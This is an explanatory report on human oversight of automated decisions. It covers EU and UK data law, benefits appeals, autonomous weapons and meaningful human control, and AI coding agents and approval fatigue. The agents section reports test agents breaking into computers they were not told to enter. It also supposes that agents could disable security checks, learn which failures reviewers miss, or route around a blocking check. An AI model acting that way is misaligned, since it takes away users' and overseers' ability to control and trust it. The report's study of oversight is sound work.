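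The Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would let companies use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. At present, a rejected applicant can argue that automation was not necessary because a clerk would have done just as well. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, warns that automation could become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it. A company that has dismissed its loan officers could then argue that it needs automation because it has no staff to make the decisions.

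The Commission presents the package as a simplification that would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Its view of Article 22 has some merit, because if "necessary" meant that no human could do the job, almost nothing would qualify. People assessed loans for centuries before computers. But the existing test also makes a company consider whether a person would be a realistic alternative, and the Commission's version would remove much of the pressure to do so.

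Member states have wavered over the change to Article 22. An early draft of their position dropped it, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, kept the article worded as a right, but its preamble still included a statement that the possibility of a human decision does not prevent an automated one. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on the final text cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The current Article 22 applies in the meantime.

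Another proposed change may matter more to people with a grievance. The Commission would let companies refuse some requests for personal data if the person wants it for a purpose other than data protection, such as evidence for an employment dispute. Uber drivers used such requests to find out how the company's software affected their work. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, argues that a right can become harder to use even if it formally remains. People will struggle to contest a decision if they cannot find out how the company made it.

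### Looser rules in Britain and America

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reversed the default by generally allowing organisations to make significant decisions by computer alone, as long as they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decision, let them give their side and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data.

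A company that screens tenants for landlords has no contract with the tenants, and they may not have consented to its automated decisions. Without their consent, it would need a law authorising those decisions in the EU, whereas in Britain it could make them and deal with complaints afterwards.

The British Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and requires organisations to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. This test is better than asking whether a person took part at all, because reviewers often approve what they see without checking. But the Act does not define how much thought is meaningful. Ministers can settle this by regulation for particular kinds of case, so they could also lower the standard without a new Act.

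The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some agencies limit their own use of AI. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs border control and immigration enforcement, revised its AI directive in 2026. MeriTalk reports that staff still may not rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denials of government benefits. But the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including this ban. The officer must consult relevant officials and record the reasons, but cannot waive legal requirements.

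A waiver could make sense in an emergency, for example if a cyberattack left staff unable to process claims by hand. But an agency is most likely to want a waiver when it has too many cases for its staff, which is also when errors can affect the most people. The directive would protect people better if an outside body had to approve each waiver, or the department had to publish it and set an end date.

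The ban on "sole" reliance is also easy to satisfy. An officer who glances at an AI's recommendation before making an arrest has not, formally, relied solely on the AI. The directive separately requires human oversight when an AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, which may cover some of these cases. AI translation does not count as sole reliance, although a mistranslated interview answer can decide the case before an officer considers it.

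### Before the decision or after it

A person can check a decision before it takes effect or hear an appeal afterwards. Suppose a machine marks the benefits of 100,000 people to be stopped, 1,000 of them by mistake. If reviewers check every case first and catch 30% of the mistakes, 300 people keep their money. If no one reviews the cases and 300 of the 1,000 appeal successfully, those 300 get their money back, but only after months without it.

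The two groups of 300 are probably different people. Reviewers find errors visible in the file, so they miss people whose file is wrong or incomplete. Appeals can correct the file, but they don't help people who did not understand the letter, never received it, or were too ill or frightened to respond. If the two methods work independently, using both would help 510 of the 1,000 people.

Michigan's unemployment system shows how appeals can fail. A 2016 audit found that the agency had not given people adequate notice of the accusations, so they could not appeal in time, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of the appeals that took place. FOX 17 (2016) reports that the backlog of all appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. One woman told Bridge Michigan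 that the state had cleared her of fraud but still intercepted her $614 tax refund.

Australia's Robodebt scheme continued even after people won appeals against their debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases. Terry Carney, a law professor who decided some of them, pointed out that these rulings were not public and that the government did not appeal, which would have produced a public ruling. Everyone who had not appealed went on paying. An agency that loses such a case should have to look for everyone else affected by the same error. This is easy with a computer, which can list every debt it calculated in the same way.

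Dutch parents could also appeal, but the judges applied the same harsh rule as the officials. Review and appeal don't help when the rule is the problem and nobody has the authority to make an exception.

Requiring a person to check every case in advance also harms people. If a machine could approve a new claim in a minute and a reviewer takes six weeks to reach it, people who qualify go six weeks without money. An agency can avoid this by letting the machine approve claims alone while requiring a person to consider every refusal. The agency will then pay some people who do not qualify, but it can audit the approvals to see whether these mistakes cost more than the reviewers would.

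How long a person can safely wait should determine which method they get. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the government must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, because they may have nothing to live on while they wait for an appeal. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing later, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need. The court weighed what the person could lose, how much an earlier hearing would reduce the risk of error, and what that hearing would cost the government.

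The same test applies to decisions made by machines. Someone whose streaming account is wrongly blocked can wait for an appeal. Someone accused of fraud should get a hearing first, and an agency recovering an old debt can easily provide one, since it has already waited years for the money. For payments that people live on, the safest rule is to keep paying until a person has heard the appeal.

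## Autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

Unlike an agency's wrongful decision to stop a benefit, a killing cannot be reversed, so any human judgement about an attack has to come before the weapon strikes. Governments have argued for more than a decade about what that judgement must include. Some want a person to approve each attack, while others think it is enough for a commander to decide where to send the weapon and what it may hit.

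### The Pentagon's three categories

The best-known definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Under this definition, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. "Selecting" means identifying the particular object or group to attack, so a missile that steers itself towards a ship chosen by an officer is not autonomous.

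The Pentagon uses three categories, which roughly match the human's place in the loop.

| Category | Who selects the target | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A person | In the loop for choosing the target |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | On the loop, able to stop the attack |
| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | Out of the loop |

A person can choose a weapon's target but have no influence afterwards. Some "fire and forget" missiles lock on to their target only after launch. The Pentagon still counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the missile starts searching. If a fishing boat sails into view at that moment, the missile may hit the boat.

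A semi-autonomous weapon may also attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not count as such a group. In The Insider's *США и РФ выступают против ограничений автономного оружия*, the military analyst David Sharp describes munitions that carry stored images of certain kinds of target. Such a munition flies without an operator, detects a tank, matches it to an image and attacks. It is autonomous under the directive's definition because a person chose only the type of target and the munition selected the individual tank.

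### Weapons near the boundary

Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and destroys enemy radar transmitters by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says it is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Yet a commander who knows which radars are in an area can predict fairly well what a Harpy will attack. Under the definition, autonomy depends on whether a person or the weapon picks the target, not on how sophisticated or dangerous the weapon is.

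The Turkish Kargu-2 drone is harder to classify. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, with no data link between the drone and its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes. The missing data link doesn't settle whether the drone was semi-autonomous, attacking a particular lorry that an operator had picked out before it lost contact, or autonomous, finding lorries by itself. The wreckage might look the same in both cases.

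Russia's V2U is a clearer example, if Ukrainian intelligence is right about it. Russia deployed the drone in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack targets where jamming has cut off all radio contact. Much of the evidence comes from Ukraine, Russia's enemy, and a drone that can choose its own targets may not do so on every flight. The tv3.lt article *Rusija ir Ukraina jau išbando, o JT ieško būdų apriboti* mentions reports that fully autonomous Russian drones have killed people in Ukraine. According to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV, activists say armies have used such drones in a few cases but not yet widely.

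An army could also turn a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one by changing its orders or a software setting, without changing the hardware. For example, the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", because they can carry out a whole mission while a person watches. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still decides whether to attack each target.

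Just Security gives a harder case. Scouts find a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can cover 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, not counting the drones' flight time, so the swarm might have to search more than 300 square kilometres for tanks that seem to belong to the original group.

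The answer should depend on how the swarm finds the tanks. If a surveillance aircraft has followed each tank since the officer approved the attack, the drones are still attacking the group the officer selected. If they attack any tank of the same model, they are selecting targets from a general class, which is not a specific group under the directive. The attack would then have changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous while the drones were in the air, without anyone deciding that it should.

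### What makes human control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered this debate in 2013 through Article 36, a British campaign group. The group takes its name from the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. It asked the British government to require meaningful human control over individual attacks. Richard Moyes, one of its founders, later explained the idea with the political scientist Heather Roff. They started from two claims they expected most people to accept: that it is wrong to let a machine use force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon.

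In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose an officer sends a drone to destroy a tank, but the crew climbs out and waves a white flag. The officer would have a decisive reason to stop the attack. The drone meets the tracking condition only if the surrender makes it stop too, either because it detects the surrender or because someone watching can call it off.

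*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to recognise that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An officer who has never seen the drone's test results would not qualify, and neither would an engineer who knows the results but not where the army will use the drone. Tracing would then depend on someone else in the chain having both kinds of knowledge.

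By these conditions, an operator can approve every strike and still lack control. Suppose software sends an operator 200 suggested targets an hour, and the operator approves them all. That leaves 18 seconds for each, too little to find out who is in a building. The operator's reasons have almost no effect on which people die, so the tracking condition fails. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 also decided to fire, but they relied on software that had misclassified the aircraft.

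A commander can keep meaningful control without approving every strike. For example, a commander might send a Harpy, a drone that attacks radars, for 30 minutes over a stretch of desert where scouts have found only enemy radars. Nobody approves the strike, but the commander has good reason to attack any radar there, understands how the drone works and can answer for the result. The commander would lose this control if the drone could drift over a civilian airport, because it cannot determine what a radar is being used for.

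Tracing also partly answers Sparrow's argument that autonomous weapons leave no one responsible. If nobody can meet the tracing condition, the army should not use the weapon. But the victims' families can then hold someone responsible only for sending the weapon, not for deciding to kill their relatives. Tracking is also incomplete, since it is unclear whose reasons should count if an officer's aims conflict with the law.

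### Is the phrase too vague?

Critics say that nobody can apply a rule that requires "meaningful" control. Two governments could sign a treaty containing that rule and disagree about which weapons comply. Just Security says the phrase is as ambiguous as the Pentagon's own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2016 American diplomats told the UN that the Pentagon's standard was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and its surroundings.

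A vague legal rule can still work if courts clarify it over many cases, as they have with drivers' duty to take reasonable care. But courts rarely examine individual attacks, and armies keep much of the evidence secret, so judges would have few chances to clarify a rule about weapons. Diplomats would therefore have to put more of the detail into the rule itself.

People could keep meaningful control of an autonomous weapon by limiting what it may attack, where, and for how long. Suppose a drone mistakes one in 200 civilian lorries for a missile launcher. If it searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour and meets four lorries, the chance of a mistaken attack is about 2%. If it searches 1,000 square kilometres for ten hours with the same density of traffic, it meets 8,000 lorries and mistakes about 40 of them for launchers. A commander using the same drone and software can therefore reasonably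 expect no mistake in the first search but be almost certain of many in the second. These limits are also easier to check than an operator's state of mind, since the drone can record its position and the time.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has proposed banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricting the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). This would still leave disputes about how predictable a weapon has to be. But it would clearly ban a drone that hunts individual soldiers, which a requirement for "meaningful human control" might not do by itself.

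### Reasons to keep a human decision

The laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants. The rule of proportionality also prohibits attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage. Applying either rule can require judgements that are hard to automate. A man with a rifle may be a soldier or a farmer guarding his sheep, and a wounded soldier becomes a protected person once he stops fighting. A bridge may be a valuable target while enemy tanks are approaching it and almost worthless after they have crossed.

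The best reply is that a commander can make these judgements in advance. If no civilians live near an airfield, the commander can decide before launch that any military aircraft parked there is a lawful and proportionate target. Software may also recognise a type of aircraft more reliably than a frightened soldier at night. This reply is convincing for radars, ships and aircraft in places that change slowly, but much weaker in a city, where people move around and a person may be a lawful target one minute and protected the next.

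Another reason is that autonomous weapons do not fit well with command responsibility. Under this legal rule, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A machine cannot commit a crime, so its commander has no guilt to share. If the swarm attacks the scattered tanks unlawfully, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

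The reply is that the commander's own decision to launch may be a crime. Someone who sends a weapon into a town knowing it cannot tell soldiers from civilians has launched an unlawful attack, and prosecutors do not need to treat the weapon as a subordinate. But a commander who honestly believed the weapon would work is hard to convict. A state may still owe compensation, as a company may under strict liability, but that would not make anyone criminally responsible. This argument therefore supports showing commanders the test results and recording who authorised the weapon, but it does not clearly require a person to approve each strike.

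Many people also think that letting a machine decide to kill someone is an affront to human dignity, even if the decision is lawful. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". A machine cannot understand what a death means, so it treats the person as a pattern that matches a description. The objection resembles the one against letting software decide that someone committed fraud, but far more is at stake.

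Like an autonomous weapon, an artillery shell does not understand death, but supporters of the dignity argument can answer that a person chose where to aim the shell. This difference matters most when a weapon picks out individual people, and hardly at all when it destroys an incoming missile. Even when the targets are people, it is hard to see why dignity should outweigh a large and well-established saving of lives. If soldiers would kill ten civilians in a battle and machines would kill five, insisting on soldiers would mean five more civilian deaths, and people may care more about surviving than about how an army chose its targets.

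Finally, autonomous weapons could start or widen a war by accident. Two opposing swarms might each classify the other's defensive move as an attack and return fire before either government knew what had happened. Knight Capital's software did its damage in under an hour on exchanges that could halt trading, but nobody can halt both sides of a battle. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. An automatic response would have left him no time to make that judgment.

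People also escalate conflicts, out of fear, pride or a desire for revenge, and a government may find it easier to tolerate the loss of a drone than the death of a pilot. An army could require human approval before its weapons fire across a border or return fire. Such limits would work much like the circuit breakers that pause trading in a stock market, except that each side controls only its own. There is little evidence about how autonomous forces would behave in a real crisis, which is a good reason to keep them away from borders where one mistake could start a war.

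### Reasons to let the weapon decide

Human soldiers make terrible mistakes and commit crimes. In 1968, American troops murdered hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than people do, because a machine does not want revenge and can wait to be fired on, since it has no life to protect.

Autonomous weapons might make fewer mistakes than soldiers, but nobody has published evidence for this comparable to the crash records of driverless cars. An enemy also has good reason to fool a weapon, while other drivers do not usually try to fool a robotaxi. Sharp notes that people make mistakes too, but also that a system may take a dummy tank for a real one or a civilian for a soldier, and he expects AI at its present stage to make errors that a person would not. Soldiers can also refuse to take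 part in a crime, which a machine built to follow orders would not do. At My Lai, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the troops and a group of villagers and helped to get the villagers out.

Autonomous weapons with a lower error rate than soldiers could still cause more deaths if they are cheap enough to make attacks more frequent. Suppose soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks and hit the wrong target in 5% of them, or 50 attacks. If autonomous weapons have an error rate of 2% but allow 5,000 attacks, 100 attacks hit the wrong target. A fair comparison has to include the attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

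AI can reduce human mistakes while leaving the decision to a person. The Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, mentions that software could check proposed targets against public maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine.

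Speed is a good reason to let machines shoot down incoming missiles, but attackers can usually choose when to strike and so have time for a person to approve it. The hardest cases arise when both sides use fast machines. If 200 drones attack a base at once, its defenders cannot approve every shot. But those shots would destroy drones, not people, so this example does little to justify a weapon that chooses human targets.

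The war in Ukraine shows that jamming is a stronger argument for removing the human. If an enemy can cut the radio link, a drone that needs human approval to strike may be useless. The usual reply is that an operator can choose the target before the drone loses contact. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian operators chose targets at airfields deep inside Russia, and drones that lost their signal could adjust their course and finish the attack. Both armies also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which cannot be jammed.

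This works for parked aircraft, but not if the drone has to find a lorry that nobody has seen yet or the target is beyond the reach of a cable. In those cases, requiring a human to select the target would mean forgoing some attacks, and perhaps losing soldiers whom those attacks would have protected. The requirement is easiest to justify where civilians are likely to be present, and hardest to justify on a front line that civilians have left.

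Some governments also fear that their enemies will gain an advantage. Sharp argues that countries that expect to fight won't give up useful weapons, especially if they doubt that China or Iran would keep its promises. He points out that some states have begun leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia.

Fear of an enemy's advantage does not justify every kind of autonomous weapon. A country facing autonomous drones needs a way to shoot them down, but it does not necessarily need drones that hunt people. An unreliable weapon can also harm the army that uses it, as the Patriot missile system did in Iraq. Verification is a harder problem because inspectors can count missiles but cannot easily see whether a drone's software requires an operator's approval, and a government could change that setting the day after they leave.

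### American policy

Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that Pentagon policy had no general rule requiring a human in the loop, and the revision did not add one. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

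The U.S. Defense Department's policy relies mainly on a review by senior officials. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development. A similar group must approve them again before troops use them, after checking the test results, the operators' training and whether the weapon is lawful. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions, and if jamming prevents it from asking, it must stop.

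Weapons exempt from this review include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as missiles and drones. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons at all. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need". This is understandable in a war, but the safeguard may disappear when officials are under the most pressure to use an untested weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed a serious interest in managing these weapons but called it an inadequate response to their ethical and legal risks.

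In June 2026 the White House issued a memorandum on the military use of AI, NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg, which obtained the document, reported that it describes a shift from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The human would move from in the loop to on the loop. The document suggests that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's enemies may require fully autonomous systems. It warns against relying too much on AI and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the laws of war, whatever tools they use.

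When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, and the new part of the doctrine concerns the future, so the two do not necessarily conflict. But the statement is not a rule, and the official did not say which decisions are "critical". A commander's decision to launch a swarm might count as critical, even if the swarm then chose every target. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack, but also no official statement ruling it out.

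The Pentagon is also expanding its use of such technology faster than its ability to supervise it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for drones and robots should begin operating by October 2027. But the office that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026), an article on a review by Congress's watchdog, the GAO.

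The GAO surveyed officials in charge of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage. But an army needs monitoring to discover whether a weapon makes more mistakes in battle than in tests.

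### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, partly over autonomous weapons. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military has used the company's tools in its operations against Iran. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that humans should make the final decision to use force. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

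Unlike the argument from dignity, Amodei's point about reliability would no longer hold if the technology became good enough. Developers are well placed to make this point because they have seen how their models fail. A company that knows its product is unsafe for some purpose would be partly responsible if it sold the product for that purpose.

The Pentagon can reply that an elected government, not a supplier nobody voted for, should decide how its army fights. If each company set its own limits, commanders might have to remember which tools they could use for which mission. A contract also binds only the company that signs it, so the Pentagon can avoid the limit by buying from a competitor. These are serious objections to relying on contracts as the main safeguard, and good reasons for Congress to set the limits itself, but they don't give a company a reason to sell something it believes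 to be unsafe.

A limit on fully autonomous weapons would also leave out much of what language models might do in a war. The company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI that plans operations and carries out multi-step tasks. Such a system could study surveillance reports and propose targets for a commander to approve. The directive classifies weapons and excludes other systems, so it is unclear how it would apply to such software. Even if the commander had only 18 seconds for each proposal, the weapon that carried out the strike would still count as semi-autonomous, and a human would make the final decision, as Amodei wanted. A rule that covers only weapons can therefore miss the point at which people lose control.

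### The UN talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Most governments want binding rules. In October 2026, 163 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Nine states abstained, including China, whose position the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde describes as carefully maintained ambiguity. Such resolutions are not binding, so supporters still needed an agreement among the convention's members.

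Supporters of legally binding rules tried to secure them at the convention's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November. About 100 countries wanted such rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. The United States had suggested spending five years on a non-binding document.

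Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters of a binding protocol first gave up that demand in the hope of winning over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning on the last night of talks, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

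Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's Swiss president also confirmed that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate". The president said the new talks would clarify which weapons the laws of war prohibit and which ones states can regulate instead.

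The states agreed to work on an instrument over the next two years but did not decide whether it would be binding. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The agreement gives governments a deadline and a text to work on, but the states that blocked binding rules in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

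Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No single country could then veto the text. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out. It could still affect them, because their allies might refuse to buy the banned weapons or to host them. Agreement might be easier if the treaty covered only weapons that target people, not those that shoot down missiles and drones. The departures from the mine treaty suggest that members of the new treaty might also leave if they came to expect a war.

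## AI agents that act without step-by-step approval

Most AI agents do office work, such as writing software, searching the web and answering email. Much like military commanders, their users can either approve every action or set limits and let the agent work on its own. Many users now choose the second option. In 2026, some agents being tested broke into computers that nobody had told them to enter.

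### How a task unfolds

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find out why the shop's website is slow and fix it. The agent is a language model with access to software tools. The model picks a first action, such as reading the server's logs, and a tool carries it out and returns the result. The model uses the result to pick the next action, and so on until it finishes or gets stuck. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median stretch of work lasts 45 seconds, according to notes on jc-aiwiki, but by January 2026 the longest ran for more than 45 minutes.

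Before the agent starts, the owner can set permissions for the files, accounts and commands it may use, and can ask to see a plan. While the agent works, the owner can approve individual steps (being "in the loop" for those steps) or watch and interrupt (being "on the loop"). Afterwards, the owner can review the result and undo it if that is still possible.

A person watching an agent won't be able to stop a deletion that takes a tenth of a second. A review of the finished work may show that a website is fast without revealing that the agent switched off a security check to speed it up. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors from its output alone.

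### What users do with approval requests

Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of the requests at that point. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they accepted 97% by August, although they rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them.

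A 97% approval rate, like other reviewers' override rates, does not prove that people have stopped reading, because most requests are probably harmless. Users may also reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they spotted a danger.

Anthropic also planted errors in a coding study for which it hired 1,053 professional testers. Once in each session, it replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that the check let through, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

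Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after at least 50 other requests. Fatigue made them worse, but they missed most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh, perhaps because they were already in the habit of clicking "approve" or didn't understand the commands.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people let it run longer. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so a developer working on a live system might be more careful. Still, Anthropic's records of real use are consistent with the experiment's results. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings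 and an AI model graded the harm.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval requests switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without an approval request.

Experience seems to change how people supervise agents. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent approve all its own steps about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they did so particularly during complex tasks. These users appear to have moved from approving each step (being "in the loop") to monitoring the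 agent and interrupting it (being "on the loop"). But an interruption may only correct a misunderstanding, so these figures don't measure how much harm monitoring prevents.

### A hundred requests a day

Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day, 250 days a year, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. That makes 25 dangerous requests a year. In the table, the catch rates of 13.6% and 89% come from Anthropic's experiment, and the other figures are illustrative.

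| Arrangement | Assumptions | Person's time per day | Dangerous actions carried out per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | None | None | 25 |
| Permissions that keep the agent out of email and live systems | These account for 15 of the 25, and the person does that work by hand | 30 minutes | 10 |
| Careful approval of every step | 30 seconds each, catches 80% | 50 minutes | 5 |
| Habitual approval of every step | 3 seconds each, catches 13.6% | 5 minutes | About 22 |
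| Watching | The agent runs for two hours, and the person stops 20% in time | 2 hours | 20 |
| Review at the end of the day | The person finds and reverses 12 of the 25 | 20 minutes | 25, with 12 later undone |
| Automated check | Catches 89% | Almost none | About 3 |
| Automated check, plus careful approval of the five riskiest steps | 2 minutes each, catches 80%; these steps include 20 of the 25 | 10 minutes | About 1 |

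Careful approval works fairly well in theory, but it takes about 208 hours a year, and few people could keep that up. Habitual approval takes about 21 hours a year and prevents only three or four dangerous actions.

Adding a person to the automated check takes about 42 hours a year, which costs about $2,500 at $60 an hour, and prevents nearly two additional dangerous actions. This is worthwhile if each of those actions would cost more than about $1,400. The calculation assumes that the person and the check tend to miss different things, and that someone can tell in advance which five steps are riskiest.

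The automated check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in an earlier test on Anthropic's own staff. At 100 requests a day, that would be about two a week, though the agent can usually find another way to do the task.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues think approval fatigue is part of a larger problem, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise agents also rely on them, and that reliance gradually weakens the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires. Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial plants, but Mitchell and colleagues identify two difficulties specific to agents.

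The person supervising an AI agent is usually also its customer. A plant operator's job is to watch the plant, whereas someone using an agent wants a finished website and has to guard against the tool that is building it. Experienced programmers take shortcuts in supervising agents, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do.

Approvals may also affect later versions of the agent. Developers can treat approvals as a sign of success and train the model to get more of them. If tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will favour those summaries, and later users will find it harder to spot a problem. An agent might even learn which failures people rarely notice.

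The evidence for this is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of chatbots and older kinds of automation, and on programmers' accounts of their own work. They describe the training loop as a possibility and call for more research on how people's abilities change. Anthropic's experiment found a decline within a session. That decline could disappear after a night's sleep, so the experiment does not show that people lose skill over months.

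Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to share the work of keeping supervisors capable of overseeing agents. Developers could make the user answer a question before a risky step, such as what assumption the approval rests on, and group related actions so that the user reviews them together. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate staff between work with and without an agent, and choose reviewers who do not benefit when the agent's work gets approved. Employers could also check whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers this way is workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike tools that make them think harder.

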